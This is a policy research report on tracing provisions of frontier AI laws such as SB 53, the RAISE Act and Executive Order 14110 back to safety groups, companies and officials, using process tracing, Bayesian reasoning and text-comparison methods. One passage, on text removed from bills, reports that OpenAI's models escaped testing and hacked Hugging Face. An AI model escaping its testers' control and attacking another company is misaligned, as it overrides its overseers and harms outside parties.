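# Tracing provisions of enacted AI laws back to safety advocates

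## The laws, the groups and what it means to trace a clause

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have adopted their first rules for frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems. Companies, trade associations, academics, legislators and governors all shaped the texts. So did a few non-profits that work mainly on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute. In this report, "safety group" means an organisation of that kind. Tracing a clause means finding where its wording or idea first appeared and how it reached the final text. Clauses of the same law can have quite different histories.

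Most recent frontier AI laws contain some version of a duty to publish a safety framework, so it is a good clause to start with. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

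There are three accounts of who put this duty into California law. In the statute's findings, the Legislature wrote that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, which points to the companies. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as building on a report by experts Newsom had convened. On the same day, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's outside backers, described the signing in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) as the end of a multi-year campaign it had led with Senator Scott Wiener and two safety groups. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had also contained a duty to write a "safety and security protocol".

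None of these accounts is false, but each suited the people who gave it. The governor had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, so he had reason to point to his own panel when he signed SB 53. Encode, which needed his signature, announced in July 2025 that new amendments to the bill would codify the panel's recommendations (Encode AI, 2025). That was probably true, but saying so was also politically useful. Public claims of credit are weak evidence until someone checks them against the texts.

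### The instruments and where they stand

**Executive Order 14110.** President Joe Biden signed this order on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the federal government about models trained using more than 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

**SB 1047**, Wiener's 2024 bill, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to third-party audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The California legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

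**SB 53.** Newsom signed this narrower successor on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides the framework duty, it requires developers to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. Companies that fail to comply face civil penalties.

**The RAISE Act.** New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators agree to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, and in November 2026 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney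 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

**The EU code of practice.** The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories, while Meta refused, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The underlying law, the EU AI Act, still binds Meta. The Commission began enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on the market before the rules applied have until 2027 to comply.

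After the revocation, the Trump administration released an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and, on 11 December 2025, issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to models before release. The December order did not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and both still stand.

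Only SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes, meaning laws that a legislature has passed and that bind private parties until a legislature repeals them or a court strikes them down. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It rests on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already grants, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Companies that sign the EU code get a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they keep to the code, so its wording matters nearly as much to them as a statute's.

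There are two reasons to trace clauses in texts that are not statutes or are no longer in force. First, later texts often reuse their wording and numbers. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that most US state bills still take their compute threshold from Biden's revoked order. Second, a study confined to bills that safety groups backed would make those groups look more powerful than they are, so the study also needs cases in which they had few allies among the decision-makers.

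### The groups and the other authors

Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a youth-led organisation, and backed both California bills. The Secure AI Project, a policy non-profit, joined it in backing SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed SB 1047, is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco research organisation that gathered signatures in 2023 for a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is best known for its open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It also grades companies on their safety practices. The Future Society works on AI governance in Europe and the United States and took part in the consultations on the EU code. METR is mainly a research organisation and tests models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 it proposed the kind of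 company policy that later became the safety framework.

Economic Security California Action also backed both California bills, but it does not count as a safety group because it is an economic advocacy group with interests beyond catastrophic risk. One of its aims in SB 53 was public access to computing power. A clause traced to it would therefore get a different verdict from one traced to Encode, even though the two organisations worked together.

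Most of the people who shaped these laws belong to no safety group. Some work at AI companies. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53 and published its own model framework for legislators to borrow from. Trade associations were largely opposed. By September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. Legislators and their staff write bills, committees rewrite them, and governors can demand changes as a condition of signing. Expert panels make recommendations that others turn into statutory language, as happened with the June 2025 Working Group report, which Newsom commissioned after his veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group.

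These groups overlap. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the Working Group report and was a vice-chair for the EU code. CSIS found that many of the same civil society organisations worked on both the EU code and the state bills, and that some of them had the same philanthropic funders. An idea that appears in both California and the EU may have spread from one to the other, or the same few people may have brought it to both.

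### Origin, influence and what would have happened otherwise

The question "Who put this in the law?" can mean three things. The first is origin, or where the words or the idea came from. The second is influence, or who changed the final text by getting a clause added, kept or removed. The third is counterfactual, or what the law would have said if a given person or group had not been involved.

New York's framework duty shows how much the answers can differ. Its wording came from California. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53. New York's legislators then made it stricter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each item in its framework, while New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the amending bill, requires a developer to describe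 "in detail" how it "handles" each one. So the duty originated in California, but legislators in Albany influenced those particular words. The counterfactual is harder to establish. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened either to substitute the California text entirely or to veto the bill. If the legislators had refused to bargain, New York might have ended up with California's law or with none.

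An organisation can strongly influence a law without writing any of it. Newsom convened his expert panel after vetoing SB 1047, a bill that two safety groups had backed, and SB 53 then drew on the panel's report. Even if every sentence of SB 53 came from the panel or from legislative staff, the safety groups might still have been a cause of the law, since without SB 1047 there would have been no veto and perhaps no panel. A group may also write a sentence that would have reached the statute anyway, because companies already followed the practice and other drafters were proposing much the same thing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* described much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies already claimed to do. If that is right, whoever drafted those parts probably had a modest counterfactual effect, though a legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary policy.

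A search for matching language will miss text that was removed from a bill, even though a removal can be the most important change anyone made to it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the hack. Wiener called that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Claiming that the vetoed SB 1047 would have prevented the incident requires guessing how companies would have behaved under it. It is much easier to establish that a definition grew narrower between two drafts, and sometimes at whose request.

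### Two meanings of "sponsor"

In New York, as in Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. The RAISE Act's sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. California calls that legislator the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and often helps to write it. In a press release on SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as the bill's sponsors. The Senate floor analysis of SB 53, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project under the heading "SOURCE". National bill trackers don't make this distinction. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the bill's sponsorship as "Democrat 2", which is a count of legislators.

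Sponsorship in the Californian sense is evidence of access, but it attaches to a whole bill and cannot identify who wrote any one clause. SB 53 kept its sponsors while its contents changed. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* shows the same three organisations already sponsoring the bill when it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. They were still its sponsors in July 2025, when Wiener added the transparency duties and an Assembly committee proposed further amendments, including third-party audits. They remained sponsors in September, after the audits had been removed.

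### A scale for origins

Five verdicts cover the possible origins of a clause. To show how they differ, this section gives five different histories to one hypothetical bill clause that requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

| Verdict | The imagined history |
|---|---|
| Drafted by a safety group | A group sends a senator's office a draft containing the sentence, and the bill repeats it. |
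| Proposed by one and written by others | A group's paper calls for fast incident reporting; legislative lawyers choose the words and the deadline. |
| Defended by one but begun elsewhere | Staff borrow the deadline from a data-breach law; trade associations ask for its removal, and a group's lobbying keeps it in. |
| Begun elsewhere | Staff borrow the deadline from a data-breach law, and no safety group plays a part that anyone can document. |
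| Undetermined | The sentence appears between two printed versions, and no available record shows who asked for it. |

"Begun elsewhere" covers companies, legislators, expert panels and older laws, so the actual source should appear beside that verdict wherever it is known. The scale measures only where a clause originated, so a group could score nothing for an entire statute and still be the reason the statute exists.

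Undetermined clauses are not rare, even in a well-documented legislature. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill defined a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 100 people. By September the figure was 50. The committee's later *SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen ways the legislature had narrowed the bill to meet opposition. The lower casualty figure, which makes the law broader, is not among them, so the list alone does not show who proposed it.

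## The records and the tests that show where a clause came from

Legislatures publish the successive versions of a bill, so it is usually easy to find out when a clause appeared. Finding out who asked for it is harder. A researcher can work backwards from the final text in five steps:

1. List the clauses separately, since each may have its own history.
2. Find the earliest public version that contains each clause.
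3. Search older texts for its wording and its idea. Earlier bills, company policies, expert reports and advocacy papers are all worth checking.
4. Write down every plausible origin, including dull ones such as a staff member copying from another statute.
5. Look for evidence, in documents and from witnesses, that would probably exist if one of these origins were true and probably not if the others were.

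Take the revenue threshold in SB 53. The version of 8 July 2025 covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their income. For a hearing on 16 July, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out an amendment, which Wiener had accepted, that limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. That dates the clause to within about a week. The staff added that Anthropic had recently referenced the same threshold, and their footnote leads to a transparency framework that the company published on 7 July. (The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million, so the question here is where the revenue test and its first number came from.)

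Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the source of the revenue figure, but there are others. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and someone could have converted that training cost into a revenue figure. One of SB 53's sponsors could also have suggested the figure privately.

The staff wanted to add a second threshold to spare smaller startups, and they quoted the Working Group's doubts about relying on computing power alone. Under the 8 July text, any new definition from the Attorney General had to apply to "well-resourced" developers. So Anthropic may have supplied the number, but the aim of sparing small companies was probably in the bill already.

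### Four tests for a suspected origin

Political scientists call this method process tracing. It tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation would leave. Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts them by whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

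Passing a straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more likely, and failing it makes the hypothesis slightly less likely. The revenue threshold appeared within nine days of Anthropic's post, which fits the idea that the staff took it from the post. But Wiener had added the transparency duties only that month, so any change to the list of covered companies was likely to come in mid-July, whoever suggested it.

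A hypothesis has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. If the staff got the number from Anthropic's framework, they must have been able to read the framework before they wrote the amendment. They were, since the company had already published it. Had the same revenue test appeared in a June version of the bill, the published framework could not have been its source. (Anthropic might still have suggested the idea privately, which is a different hypothesis and needs its own evidence.)

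Passing a smoking-gun test does much to confirm a hypothesis, while failing one weakens it only slightly, because most true explanations leave no such evidence. An email in which a committee consultant wrote "let's use Anthropic's number" would be a smoking gun. The footnote is weaker evidence because the staff wrote that Anthropic had referenced the threshold, not that they had borrowed it from Anthropic. A drafter who got a number elsewhere might still cite a company to show that industry could accept it.

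A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and rules out the others. A complete drafting file, with every suggestion the staff received and what they did with each, might provide one, but outsiders rarely see such a file.

Collier warns against treating these categories rigidly. A document that is only a straw in the wind to one researcher can be a smoking gun to another who knows how the committee works.

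### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the logic behind the tests. To compare two possible origins, A and B, in the light of some evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The posterior odds, on the left-hand side, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The posterior odds are how much more likely A is than B given the evidence. The prior odds, the first term on the right, are the same comparison before the evidence. The likelihood ratio, the last term, is how much more probable the evidence would be if A were true than if B were true. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same.

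In an appendix to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015), Andrew Bennett uses an example from research on why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. He supposes a 40% chance that a moral taboo explains a given case. Evidence that officials raised moral objections would be 90% likely if the taboo explanation were true, but 70% likely even if it were false, since leaders often cite principles for show. Finding this evidence raises the probability of the taboo explanation only to 46%, but failing to find it lowers the probability to 18%, which makes this a hoop test. Complaints about the taboo from officials who wanted to use the weapons would be 20% likely if the explanation were true and 5% likely if it were false. Finding such complaints raises the probability from 40% to 73%, while failing to find them lowers it only to 36%, which makes this a smoking-gun test.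 Evidence that is unlikely under an explanation can therefore still strongly support it, as long as the evidence is much less likely under the rival explanation.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the four labels because evidence varies in strength by degree. They also want researchers to compare an explanation with specific rivals instead of with its negation, which could mean almost anything. And if three explanations look equally plausible at the start, as Bennett says his do, each should start with a probability of one third, not 40%. Their advice suits legislative history, where comparing Anthropic with other possible sources of a clause is much more useful than asking only whether it came from Anthropic.

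The table below applies it to SB 53's revenue threshold. **All the probabilities are invented to show the method.** The timing column gives the chance that the clause would have appeared when it did. The citation column gives the chance that the staff would then have cited Anthropic.

| Possible origin of the $100 million figure | Starting probability | Timing | Citation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
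| Staff took it from Anthropic's framework | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 67% |
| Staff adapted SB 1047's training-cost figure | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 11% |
| A sponsor suggested it independently | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 22% |

Each result is the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the total of the products for all three rows. Bayes' rule can also be used to compare two rows. Anthropic and a sponsor start at even odds. The timing multiplies Anthropic's odds by 1.5 and the citation multiplies them by 2, so the final odds are 3 to 1 in favor of Anthropic. Anthropic's odds against SB 1047 are 6 to 1.

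The made-up citation figure for SB 1047 is low because staff noted that SB 53's compute threshold matched one in SB 1047, and they would probably have said the same of the revenue figure if it had come from that bill. The sponsor's figure is higher because staff who took a number from an advocacy group might prefer to cite a company that accepted it. Someone who thinks staff would do this routinely could raise the sponsor's figure from 0.4 to 0.8, which would shrink Anthropic's lead over the sponsor to 1.5 to 1.

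Fairfield and Charman concede that the numbers in qualitative work are partly arbitrary, but they think the main practical use of the arithmetic is that writing the numbers down shows exactly where two people disagree. Here the disagreement would be about how committee staff choose their citations, and someone could ask the staff.

Two accounts of a clause's origin can also both be true, as they would be if a sponsor had sent Anthropic's post to the committee. In a 2019 addendum, Collier points to later work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that overlap, and Fairfield and Charman suggest listing each such mixture as a separate hypothesis. On present evidence, the best verdict for the $100 million figure is "begun elsewhere", probably with Anthropic. The staff's citation supports that verdict, and the decimals add no further support.

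### Comparing texts by computer

Searching older texts by hand takes a long time, so researchers have adapted software that detects plagiarism. The simplest kind cuts each document into overlapping strings of, say, ten words and looks for strings that two documents share. A more flexible technique, local alignment, comes from genetics. It starts from a shared string and extends the match outwards, adding points where the texts agree and subtracting points where they differ, until there are too many differences. It can find a copied passage in two otherwise different sections, even if someone has edited it.

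Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used both techniques on the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010. The act's bill number first belonged to a six-page proposal about mortgages for service members, whose text the Senate replaced, so following that bill through Congress reveals little about where the act's clauses came from. The researchers compared the act with almost 29,000 versions of bills from the same Congress. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204 bills but all opposed the act, so a clause can come from opponents of the law that contains it.

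Studies have looked for the influence of outside groups on US state legislation. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies together with mostly Republican state legislators to write model bills, which members then introduce at home. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from these proposals, which was only about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of those enacted.

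USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity searched more widely, covering model bills from many organisations. The two newspapers found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from such models over eight years, and more than 2,100 of those bills became law.

In Europe, a website called LobbyPlag did something similar in 2013 with the data protection regulation then before the European Parliament. It grew out of a discovery by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*, Schrems noticed that amendments from members of the Parliament (MEPs) closely resembled papers by Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation. The Daily Dot reported 64 instances of identical text. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*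 briefing reported that 25.45%, 23.64% and 22.73% of the amendments from three British MEPs, respectively, contained lobbyists' content.

These figures count amendments that MEPs proposed, not text that became law. The Independent reported a counter-accusation that the MEPs leading the privacy campaign had also copied suggestions that suited them. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, argued that finding a lot of lobbying is at most the start of an analysis, because you still have to ask what the politics were.

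### Why matching words can mislead

Much legal language is boilerplate, the standard phrasing that drafters use to set up a commission, require a report or protect whistleblowers. When Wilkerson and colleagues tested their software against human readers, it caught 97.3% of the policy ideas that two texts shared, but only 65% of the matches it flagged were real. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, and the researchers had to train the software further to screen it out. This is a serious problem for AI laws because a whistleblower clause in SB 53 may resemble one in a safety group's proposal simply because both resemble the labour code.

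Two texts may also match because both drew on a third. The Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* found that a Wisconsin abortion bill from 2015 was almost identical to a Louisiana bill from 2012, apart from misspellings and formatting. Wisconsin may have copied Louisiana, or both states may have used the same model bill. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) gives an example in which the third text is known. Guidance from West Virginia and Utah shares wording with a template by an organisation called TeachAI. The paper counts strings of five, eight and ten words shared across such documents, and cautions that the counts do not show which document influenced which.

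The RAISE Act poses the same problem, since much of its wording came from SB 53. If a sentence in the New York law matched a safety group's paper, the group might have lobbied in Albany, but it might equally have lobbied only in Sacramento or copied the sentence from SB 53.

Dates give only limited evidence of which text borrowed from the other. A bill is often public for months before it becomes law, and other people borrow from it in the meantime. A group can also publish a proposal long after sharing it privately with a legislator. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove from text alone that one bill inspired another.

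Language models may soon make it even harder to tell where a clause came from. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a strong increase in undisclosed use of these models in British and Swedish parliamentary texts, especially over the last year or two. If two offices ask the same model for an incident-reporting clause, they could get similar sentences without any contact with each other.

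The opposite error is to miss an idea because someone has reworded it. The Affordable Care Act's requirement that individuals buy health insurance had appeared in Republican bills in 1993 and in the Massachusetts reform of 2006. Mitt Romney, the state's governor at the time, said he got the idea from Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A search for matching ten-word strings would be unlikely to reveal that history. The newspapers' search for model bills could also miss reworded ideas, since it detected only near-verbatim copying.

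Newer software compares meaning instead of words. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, used it to link MEPs' speeches to lobby groups' position papers. They had no list of true links, so they checked their results against retweets and MEPs' disclosed meetings. Their best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to suggest where to look, but an MEP and a lobby group can hold the same opinion without either having persuaded the other.

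### What each kind of record can prove

Text comparison produces suspects. To choose between them, a researcher needs other records, which vary in what they can establish.

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bill versions | When words entered or left the text | They carry no names |
| Committee analyses | What staff gave as a source or reason, and who took sides | Staff decide what to credit |
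| Position letters | That a group asked for a particular change by a certain date | Several groups may have asked for the same thing |
| Testimony | What a witness urged in public | Drafters may have settled the text already |
| Lobbying filings | That an organisation paid to influence a bill | They seldom go down to the clause |
| Interviews | Private talks and abandoned drafts | Memory and self-interest |
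| A group's own claims | That the group wants credit, and sometimes where to look | An incentive to exaggerate |

A legislator's denial that a bill came from an outside source is weak evidence, even when it is sincere. The newspapers' reporters spoke to more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 either did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill themselves. Five insisted that a bill was their own work when several passages matched a model almost word for word. Privacy International likewise reported that MEPs often failed to remember their own amendments.

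Testimony is stronger evidence when it reflects badly on the speaker, because people don't usually invent stories that make them look bad. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?*, quotes Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, admitting that as a state legislator he took credit for ideas from ALEC meetings. He would bring them home, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that ‘It’s mine.’"

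Groups' own claims can be useful but need more care. Hertel-Fernandez relied on an internal ALEC list of 231 state enactments in 1995 for his main measure. ALEC also claimed 115 enactments for 2009. His later count with Kashin, 1,573 over 19 years, averages about 83 a year. The counts cover different sets of model bills, so the gap does not prove that ALEC exaggerated. But ALEC had told its corporate members that they would find no better return elsewhere, and an organisation that sells its influence has reason to count generously. Safety groups may have a similar incentive, since they also raise money.

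The best evidence is agreement between different kinds of records. Wilkerson and colleagues matched the Affordable Care Act's right to breaks for breastfeeding employees to two identical bills from June 2009, one by Senator Jeff Merkley and one by Representative Carolyn Maloney. Maloney's website also claimed credit for the provision. The match and the claim are convincing together, but either alone would be weaker, because a politician could be boasting and matching texts could both come from an earlier source.

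### What the public is allowed to see

**California** has the fullest public record of the four jurisdictions covered here, up to the point where private negotiation begins. Committees publish detailed analyses that list supporters and opponents, and since 2016 the state constitution has required the final text of a bill to be online for 72 hours before the last vote. Organisations that employ lobbyists report quarterly on their spending and on the bills they tried to influence, but they do not have to disclose the wording they wanted. The Legislative Open Records Act exempts preliminary drafts and members' correspondence, and a request for records about SB 53 was refused. A separate public records law exempts the governor's correspondence.

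New York's lobbyists must report every two months which bills they worked on and whom they lobbied, which is more than California requires. In other respects the record is thinner. Each bill has a sponsor's memo, but committees do not publish analyses like California's. The Freedom of Information Law gives the public access to only a fixed list of legislative records. The governor's office counts as an agency under that law, so it must answer requests but can withhold some internal deliberations. After the governor acts on a bill, the state keeps a "bill jacket", a file that often includes letters from agencies and outside groups. The file need not include negotiating drafts, such as Hochul's redline of the RAISE Act.

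In the **European Union**, Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens and residents a right to documents held by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The institutions can refuse if release would seriously undermine a pending decision or would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. Lobbyists join a public register, and MEPs have to publish their meetings with them. An analysis excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* counted 38 meetings in the current parliamentary term between Meta and MEPs from three groups on the right. It also found that most of Meta's meetings with far-right MEPs in one week of December 2025 mentioned the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. These records show that Meta had access and what topic was raised, but not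 what wording it asked for.

The **White House** discloses the least. It publishes the final text of an executive order but normally no earlier drafts. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest staff. It does cover agencies such as the Department of Commerce, but they can withhold advice that officials gave before a decision. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting a president's records five years after he leaves office, though he can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve. The earliest date for requests is therefore 2030 for Biden's order and 2034 for the orders of Trump's second term, if he serves to the end. Federal lobbying reports list the issues and the offices that lobbyists contacted, but not the individual officials or the wording they sought, and the White House does not have to publish its visitor logs. For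 years to come, anyone tracing a clause in an executive order will have to rely mostly on earlier public proposals and on what former officials choose to disclose.

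## Biden's 2023 executive order: the reporting duty and RAND's part in it

Most of Executive Order 14110 told federal agencies what to do, but section 4.2 also put a duty on private companies. Under the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from every company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Each company had to report:

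- the training runs it had under way or planned, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities

Section 4.2 required anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power. It did not require anyone to pass a test or obtain a licence, so it did not prevent a company from releasing a model the day after reporting alarming test results.

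The order left the exact coverage to the Commerce Department and set interim thresholds. A model counted if its training had used more than 10^26 operations in total, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if it sat in one data centre, had very fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the main model threshold. (Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so a month or more is likelier.) As late as September 2024, no publicly available model had crossed 10^26, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*

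Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies the main basis as section 705, which lets the president obtain information from industry for the national defense. The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis" and in peacetime. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal, partly because they saw the act as a tool for production, not restriction. The institute thought the published objections were weak but agreed that the use was historically unusual. The Commerce Department said in January 2024 that it had begun to require the reports.

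An unusual legal basis is helpful to anyone tracing a clause, because two drafters are unlikely to hit on it independently.

### Politico's report and RAND's reply

In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had helped write the order. RAND is a large non-profit that has researched national security and domestic policy for 75 years. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the article in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. He wrote that, according to Politico, RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. Cruz also wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

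The senior information scientist was Jeff Alstott. Before joining RAND, he and Matheny worked together in the Biden White House, at both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*.

In Cruz's summary, a RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported that RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday described its job as researching critical topics and sharing the results. RAND has also said that Matheny personally had no role in crafting the order.

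Cruz was hostile to the order, which he saw as an attempt to control speech. He also wrongly called the funder Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. But Cruz had no reason to understate RAND's role, so his report of the spokesperson's more modest account is probably fair.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, including a gift of $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records that Matheny could spend the gift at his discretion. He divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had recommended the gift.

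Politico also interviewed Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw Biden's work on AI, for an account that credited the White House. Both accounts can be right. The order also covered immigration, workers' rights, privacy and civil rights, and nobody has suggested that RAND wrote most of it. Reed and his colleagues had the final say over any draft RAND sent them.

### The proposals that came first

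Muehlhauser and Matheny each published policy ideas six months before the order, within two days of each other. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published on 17 April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) suggested that the government track advanced chips, license large clusters, track and license the development of frontier models, and require tight security and independent testing. He said none of the ideas were original to him.

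Matheny's proposal was much closer to the order than Muehlhauser's. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April, Matheny (2023) urged using "Defense Production Act authorities" to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Section 4.2 of the order has the same legal basis and covers the same three things. Muehlhauser's list does not mention the act.

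An unsigned memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, goes into more legal detail. It cites section 705 by its number in the US Code and describes this use of it as "novel, though credible". Its example thresholds are the same as those in Matheny's April testimony. The memo is undated, but it mentions as recent a government request for comment that came out that April. It shows that someone had worked out the legal theory, but without an author or a firm date, it doesn't show who thought of it first.

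So the match between Matheny's proposal and the order is unlikely to be a coincidence, but whether the idea began at RAND or in the White House is less clear. Matheny and Alstott had recently left the White House, and they could have developed the plan there or discussed it with colleagues who stayed.

By July, others were asking for something similar. The White House science office had invited advice on AI policy in May, and GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that frontier developers report training runs above a threshold. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research non-profit that works mainly on risks from advanced AI, so it counts as a safety group. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also recommended measures for frontier models in its *Response to OSTP “National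 Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information* (2023).

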